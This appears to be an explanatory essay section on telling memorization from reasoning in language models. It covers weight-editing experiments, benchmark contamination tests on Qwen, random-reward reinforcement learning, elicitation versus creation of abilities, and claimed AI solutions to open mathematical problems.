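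Researchers can also change the model instead of the question. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a model's weights that seemed to support recitation, then measured which other abilities remained.

The method uses curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. For a single memorized text, a small move in the right direction can greatly raise the loss. That direction differs from text to text, so each such direction has almost no curvature when averaged over many texts. Directions used by a mechanism that many texts share still have high average curvature. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for memorized content.

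To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B. For each weight matrix they edited, they recorded the inputs and the gradients, which describe how changes in the matrix's outputs would affect the loss. They then split the matrix into components, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. The estimated curvature of a component is

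curvature of component (i, j) = λᵢ × μⱼ

where μⱼ is the average strength of the input pattern and λᵢ that of the gradient pattern. The method keeps the components with the highest values until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. Suppose the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. With a threshold of 60%, only the first component remains. Merullo and colleagues used this threshold in three of the model's 32 layers.

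They first checked the method on an image classifier that had learned random labels for 10% of its training images. The classifier could only have memorized those labels. Removing low-curvature components reduced the share of these images that it gave the random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share that it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

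In the language model, the edit reduced exact recitation of memorized web passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Recitation of famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the layers, fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With a competing method, which learns to suppress a given list of passages, the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations.

### Which abilities survived

| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
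|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

The two rows on factual questions are the most informative comparison. They include TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could still find an answer in a page but was worse at answering from its weights alone, so the edit mainly damaged recall rather than the ability to read or follow the question.

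The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city changed by a few points at most. Merullo and colleagues ranked the facts using an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the order is approximate. The edit keeps components that many inputs use, and facts that appear in many texts may depend on those components.

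The retention figures can overstate how much skill survived because they do not subtract correct guesses. On a yes/no task where the original model scored 60%, an edited model that only guessed would keep 83% of the original accuracy. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase of about 0.26 bits per token. Curvature was not essential for suppressing recitation in this model, since a simpler method that cut the matrices down by their size did about as well.

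### What the loss of arithmetic means

Arithmetic fell further than recall of facts, even though a rule can produce every arithmetic answer. In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model's solution matched the original's word for word until the last step, where it added the right three numbers but got 220 instead of 260. On a harder version of MMLU, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%.

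One explanation is that the model had stored many sums. The test included two-digit addition, which has only 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers. Storing all their sums separately would take about 61,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that would fill fewer than 17,000 of the model's 7 billion parameters, so capacity does not rule this out.

The other explanation is that the model adds using a precise procedure that ordinary text rarely requires. The edit deletes components that matter little on average, and these could include an adding mechanism even if it works for numbers the model has never seen. Merullo and colleagues accept both possibilities. Their result shows that arithmetic depends on specialized weights, which could hold either memorized answers or a method for adding.

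Changing the task and editing the weights in the same experiment could help to show whether a model recalls arithmetic answers or computes them. Researchers could test the model before and after the edit on common two-digit sums and on sums of long random numbers, which it cannot have stored. If the edit damaged only the common sums, the model had probably been recalling stored answers. If it damaged both about equally, the model had probably lost part of a procedure. Removing a similar amount of weight at random would show whether any damage of that size harms arithmetic.

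## Judging claims that a model reasons in new ways

Developers and researchers cite higher test scores and solutions to open problems as evidence that models reason in new ways. The claim that a model reasons in a new way can mean that it had not stored the answer, that it had not stored the method, or that training gave it an ability it had lacked. These three claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others. A model that correctly adds two random 40-digit numbers has almost certainly never seen the sum, but it may have stored the method taught in primary school.

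| Claim | Evidence for it | What can undermine the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model had not stored the answer | It solves problems that are newer than its training data, or that no one had solved | The model had seen a semantic duplicate, or could look up the solution |
| The model had not stored the method | Experts find no earlier work that uses the same steps | The method was known in another field or under another name |
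| Training created the ability | Before that training, the model fails on the same new problems even with many attempts | The earlier model made too few attempts or lost marks for its answer format |

The third claim always concerns a particular stage of training, because a language model starts with random parameters and gets all its abilities from training. Most of the recent argument is about reinforcement learning, which developers apply after the model has learned from a large body of text.

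### Truncated problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether Qwen2.5, a family of open models with high scores in mathematics, had memorized the problems in common benchmarks. They gave the models only the beginning of each problem. In MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, one problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B filled in the missing condition, that 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

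The table shows how often two models completed a problem word for word from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, a US school competition | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024, a harder US competition | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath, university-level problems | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

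Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of those in LiveMathBench. A model cannot use mathematical skill to recover the missing half of a question, and the low LiveMathBench score indicates that this model rarely guesses it. This is strong evidence that the model had memorized much of MATH-500.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the test with the first 80% of each problem. Three Qwen models correctly answered 58% to 60% of the MATH-500 problems and 0% to 3.3% of the AIME 2025 problems. This comparison is weaker than the text-completion comparison in the table, because AIME problems are hard to answer even in full, while completing a problem's text does not require solving it.

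Neither test shows how much of Qwen's MATH-500 score depends on stored answers.

### Gains from random rewards

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each problem and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct rewards with random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from what the model had already learned and from the training questions.

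Wu and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen's score but raised Llama's little or not at all. They attribute the difference to memorized answers that random rewards help Qwen retrieve. Shao and colleagues instead attribute it to Qwen's habit of writing its reasoning as program code without running it, which goes with higher accuracy. Random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. The test format also inflated the gain. Wu and colleagues measured the starting score with a chat template that the base model had not been trained on, and much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to its score without the template.

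To remove stored answers, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained models on 700 of these and tested them on 300 others, first with five-step and then with ten-step expressions. Since the answers often have many decimal places, they gave partial credit for close ones:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. A tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200 and the model gives 200.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.799.

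Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards produced only small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, which faded on ten-step ones. Reversed rewards caused its performance to collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

The experiment supports that conclusion but cannot establish it alone. Long decimal calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides whether the model has memorized them. They leave little room for choosing a better method, and writing the reasoning as code may not help. A closer control would use newly written problems of the same type and difficulty as those in MATH-500.

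### Can stored answers explain all of it?

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, trace the retrieval of stored answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to layers 18 to 20. When they restored some of the original weights in those layers after training with faulty rewards, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems but did not change on LiveMathBench.

Their definition of "leaked" weakens this evidence. They counted a problem as leaked if the model failed it before the training and solved it afterwards, so problems it solved through a real improvement in skill would also count. The label is also unreliable, since the original model solved 78% of the leaked problems in this comparison, although by definition it had failed them.

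Yan and colleagues also built a detector for problems that trigger this retrieval, and damped 50 neurons whenever it fired. It fired on 79 of 128 leaked problems that the model had answered correctly, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. This links about 15% of the improvements to those neurons. Scores on four newer benchmarks barely changed, but the detector fired on only 3 of their 330 problems, so the neurons were rarely damped.

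Other results suggest that contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a Llama model that had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Training with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before one version of the training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply. Stored answers may still have contributed to this gain, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and the stronger one show contamination on MATH-500. However, a smaller Qwen model, which may also be contaminated, did not make similar gains, so contamination may not be enough to produce them.

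Chen and colleagues explain the gains by the number of correct answers a model already produces. Suppose n of its G answers to a problem are correct. With correct rewards, the total push toward those answers is n(G − n)/G. By their calculation, random rewards reduce this push by an average of

n × (G − n) / G

If 12 of 16 answers are correct, the loss is 3, and if 14 are correct, it is 1.75, so random rewards disrupt strong models less. But the average loss equals the whole push that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards do not favour correct answers on average. This helps explain why strong models are more stable when trained with random rewards, but not why they improve.

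The best evidence against a pure contamination account comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used newly generated school arithmetic and saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. At the end of the main training stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. After another 5 billion tokens of training on a mixture with more task-focused data, they raised it by 26.8 points, from 13.5%. The model cannot have stored the answers to these problems, but it may have learned the method from the added data.

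The gain was unreliable. Half of the eight runs from that checkpoint reached 59% to 77.5%, and those runs account for most of the average gain. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. A study with one checkpoint and one or two runs could easily show a large gain or none.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training contained no math problems and no information about correct answers, and choosing the best of 32 runs can add at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information about those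 answers. The successful run must therefore have made an existing ability easier to use.

### What 208 bits can change

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, limited how much reinforcement learning could add by training only 13 numbers. Their method changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest components of the existing matrix, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the v values, which different layers can share. At 16 bits each, 13 values take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

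With this change, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, but the size of the gain is less certain. Morris and colleagues give a starting score of 76%, which would make the gain 15 points. However, their main table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one. In that table, training 13 parameters on harder problems raises this model's score to 91.8%, a gain of about 4 points.

The argument works with both figures. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a 15-point gain means about 198 more correct answers and a 3.6-point gain about 47. If an answer takes 10 bits, storing 47 of them takes 470 bits, more than twice the 208 bits that the 13 parameters can hold. Training supplied far more information than the update could keep, up to 90,000 yes/no rewards from 7,500 problems with four answers each and three passes.

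The 13 parameters therefore cannot contain a list of the answers. They could contain a short rule, since the 13 characters of "print(2**100)" take only 104 bits. But those characters are useful only to a computer that already has the programming language, just as the trained values depend on the 7.6 billion parameters they modify. The gain must rely almost entirely on what the original model already contained.

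A model's improvement after training could reflect skill or stored answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, which fits either explanation.

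Their other benchmarks do not settle the question. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy by 10 points on MATH-500, 12.7 on AIME 2024 and 24.5 on AMC, all sets that Qwen2.5 models could partly complete from memory. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points on MinervaMath, where they could complete almost nothing. This looks like retrieval, but training 196 parameters raised MinervaMath accuracy by 11.4 points. Testing the model with the 13-parameter update on newly written problems would be more informative. If the gain remained, the update would have made a skill easier to use. If it disappeared, the update had probably helped the model retrieve answers.

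Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, did worse with so few parameters, reaching 83%. Morris and colleagues think this method wastes capacity on wording irrelevant to the answer. A small update can therefore fail because of the training method even when the original model has the ability.

### Eliciting an ability or creating one

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities usable, higher scores do not support the third claim. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines elicitation as raising the probability of outputs a model could already produce within a practical budget of attempts and computation, and creation as extending the range of outputs it can produce within that budget.

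They show how large a gain elicitation can give. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of such training gives an answer y to a question x the probability

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z

p₀ is the original probability, R the reward, β the strength of the penalty, and Z a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives correct solutions 0.1% of the time, a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Its probability rises from 0.1% to about 96%, even though the original model could already produce it.

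If the starting probability were 10⁻¹², the same training would raise it to only about 2 in 100 million. In practice it would rise even less, because the model would almost never produce a correct solution for the program to reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) also conclude from controlled experiments that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the original model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

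Researchers often test for elicitation with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000. If the original model catches up with the trained one as k grows, training mainly made successes more frequent. Tu and colleagues cite several studies with this result, and others in which longer training or different rewards led to solutions that the original model did not reach by repeated sampling.

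Such comparisons require the same settings for both models. When Tu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts under standard settings, one model scored 30.9% on AIME 2024 instead of the 46.7% its developers had reported. Most of the other differences they found were smaller, and some scores were higher than reported.

Even a thorough search can miss an existing ability. If the original model fails all 1,000 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). In the example above, training would raise 0.3% to nearly 99%. When training can amplify rare successes this much, 1,000 failures are weak evidence that training created the ability.

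*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable steps can produce chains of reasoning that were absent from the original model. It starts from tasks that the model can already do in part. If a solution needs ten independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in about 35% of attempts. Whether someone calls this a new ability or an improvement in old ones may depend on whether they look at complete solutions or individual steps.

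Wu and colleagues' result on generated arithmetic could reflect either new reasoning or more reliable use of existing skills. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Stored answers cannot explain this, so training improved a real skill. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model could not have produced such solutions, and greater reliability at each step could explain the gain.

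Search can take a system further than repeated sampling. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each one. Sampling complete proofs succeeds about once in 10²⁰ tries. If a checker can confirm each step before the model continues, the system needs about 100 tries per step, or 1,000 in total. Li and Liu count such a change in how solutions are found as creation. The ability belongs to the model and the checker together, and the model alone might still fail.

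Mao and colleagues measure reachability, the highest average performance that a given kind and amount of training can produce, which avoids having to choose between the two terms. Two OLMo checkpoints each scored 3.5% on their arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A low score before training therefore does not show that an ability is missing. Excess description length can be used to address the same question by measuring how many bits the training data had to supply.

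These disagreements depend partly on the budget. A model that fails to show an ability in 100 attempts may show it in a million, so a claim that training created the ability means little without the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of training. The claim is strongest when the earlier model fails on new problems even with the same tools and a much larger budget, and when small updates or random rewards do not produce the same gain.

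### Problems that no one had solved

Open problems give the clearest evidence for the first claim, because a model cannot have stored a proof that did not exist when it was trained. In 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis stated that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the hardest cases.

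*The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI released its AI's refutation on October 26 with a proof checked in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Anthropic published another refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. An exponent of n / log₂ n, for example, would be about 100 for 1,000 variables, and it would become a smaller fraction of n as n grew.

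According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model cannot have copied it from there. Many earlier papers assumed the hypothesis was true, so recalling the usual view would have led a model to the wrong answer.

The second claim, that the method was new, is harder to judge because a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the previous ones but does not compare the proof with earlier work. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This suggests that experts could connect the result to familiar ideas once they knew it, but does not show that the original proof only recombined those ideas. Human proofs also use known lemmas and techniques, so a fair test would be whether the AI's proof combines them in a less familiar way than human proofs of similar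 results do.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot measure how original a proof is. A short program can list every possible proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proves a given theorem. Once the theorem is stated, that proof has a very short description, however original it is. The program would take far too long to run, so a useful measure has to limit computing time, as epiplexity does. Researchers could train a reference model only on papers from before the discovery and measure how many bits it needs to encode the proof. Unusual notation would also raise that number, so they would need to compare several versions of the same argument.

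Some impressive results use arguments that were already known. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. The formal proof was new, but mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s. The result shows that the agents could fill in details and translate an argument into a formal language, but it is not evidence that AI discovered why the theorem is true.

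A model can also find a published solution that its users did not know about. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, which was useful literature search but not new mathematics. Researchers who claim a discovery therefore need to search for earlier solutions as well as check the date of the training data, particularly if the model had access to the internet.

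A solved open problem also leaves the third claim undecided. It shows that the final system could find a solution, but not which stage of training made this possible. An earlier version of the model might have succeeded with the same tools and more attempts.

### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

Many open problems have now been solved, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for one or two. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

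The analysis also found that the AI results were not concentrated in counterexamples, which may require clever search more than new theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. These shares are weak evidence of whether the methods were new, because proofs and counterexamples can both use familiar techniques.

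The figure of 32 in 100 is the share of famous problems that were resolved, not the chance that an AI system will solve a problem it attempts. Suppose AI produced all 32 solutions. Developers could have reached the same list of solved problems by making one attempt at each of 40 problems, a success rate of 80%, or 1,000 attempts at each of the 100 problems, a success rate of about 0.03%.

Developers have more reason to publish successes than failed attempts. They may also choose problems that look suitable for their systems, and famous problems attract more effort than obscure ones. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to fix the list of problems in advance and record every attempt, including the computation used and any human help. They could also test whether later training created the ability by running earlier versions of the same model on the list with the same amount of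 computation.
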